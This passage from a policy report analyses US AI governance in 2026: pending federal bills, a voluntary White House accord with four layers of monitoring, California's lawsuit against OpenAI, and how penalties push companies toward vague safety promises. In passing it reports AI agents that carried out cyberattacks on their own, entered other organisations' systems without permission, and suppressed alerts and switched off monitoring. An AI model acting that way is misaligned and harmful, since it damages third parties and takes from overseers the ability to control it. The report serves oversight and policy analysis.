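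This power covers internal use, which the EU's may not, but it is meant for catastrophic risks, which involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The strange messages and the crashed server at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack would hardly have met that standard, even if an official had known about them.

#### The bill's prospects

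The FRONTIER Act was not law as of early December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

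The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the bill targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. Trahan's revision, which she outlined on 19 November, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, possibly without waiting for an imminent catastrophe. She had not yet published the full text.

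Two other proposals would give the government more direct control. Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for federal AI charters would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release, which is close to the approval that current laws don't require. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that attack, which began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

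### The White House Accord

While Congress was debating these bills, the White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
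2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

These layers closely resemble the three lines of defence that banks use, followed by an outside auditor and a board committee. They would fill a gap at companies without an independent committee or outside assessor.

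The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Business Standard notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a test method. The signatories will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

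None of the published descriptions of the accord gives anyone the power to stop a release. A board committee that must ensure that problems are fixed could argue that the release should wait until they are, but management could reply that it will fix them after the launch, and nothing in the four layers settles the argument. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware are much clearer, because they give a named committee the power to halt a release.

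A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells the public that independent auditors check its models, a state can accuse it of deceiving consumers. California has made this kind of accusation against OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. Reuters described it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out on their own. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

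IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models, and allowed agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

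According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing, all of which the company reported to the state. These incidents don't amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office alleges the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

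OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. Other companies may have the same problem, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, but that supports rules for all companies more than it justifies OpenAI's conduct in July.

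The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each defendant committed 80 violations, one per incident, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

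The request for a court order may matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. If the state wins such an order, a lawsuit about past conduct would impose conditions on OpenAI's future conduct, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it broke them. The judge would face the familiar problem of writing conditions specific enough for someone to check.

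#### Punishing companies for what they disclose

Much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own reports. Bonta cites the 80 incidents and the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A rival that looked less carefully for such incidents, or disclosed less about them, would have given a prosecutor less evidence.

The state can't ignore what a company admits, but it can punish concealment more heavily. In 1994 Shavell and Louis Kaplow showed that a lower penalty for people who report their own violations needn't weaken deterrence. If a company has a one in ten chance of being caught and the fine is $10 million, its expected fine is $1 million. Charging it slightly less than $1 million if it confesses barely changes the expected cost of a violation, and the state learns about far more violations. This works less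 well when the company doesn't know about its violations, as OpenAI apparently didn't for several days in July.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

A more basic weakness of laws that punish a company for breaking its own framework is that they encourage companies to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises 20 days of outside testing before every release, another promises outside testing "as appropriate", and both give their evaluators four days. Under SB 53, the first company has clearly broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, so the law punishes the company that promised more.

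Those words are already common. Charnock and colleagues quote them from the passages on outside evaluation in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each written a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law, while keeping more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy. This is consistent with penalties discouraging specific promises, although lawyers tend to draft legal filings narrowly anyway.

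But companies evidently have other reasons to avoid firm commitments, since they were vague before they faced these penalties. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 already had few specifics, and xAI removed its capability thresholds that August, months before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after the law was in force, but its chief scientist blamed competition.

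The fines are also too small to change much. At its average revenue rate for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. A fine of that size is unlikely to make a company follow its framework or rewrite it to promise less. The federal bill's fine of $1 million per violation per day could reach $365 million over a year, which would give a company a serious reason to keep its promises, but also to make fewer of them.

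Specific promises also have some commercial value. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the company that commits to 20 days of outside testing, and researchers can embarrass a company by comparing its framework with its competitors'. SB 53 and the federal bill both require a company that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days, so a company can weaken a promise, but not in secret. This requirement does not address frameworks that were vague from the beginning.

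Legislators can reduce the problem by not letting the company set the whole standard. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must assess and reduce systemic risks even if its framework doesn't promise to. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for every framework, and the verification organisations it provides for would judge whether the largest companies' safeguards were good enough.

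A minimum requirement helps only if it is specific. If a rule only requires companies to "identify risk thresholds", a company can choose one as vague as "severe harm". A more specific rule could require every company to give a qualified outside evaluator at least 20 business days with the release version before launch. Compliance could be checked by comparing the access log with the launch date, and no company could escape the rule by promising less.
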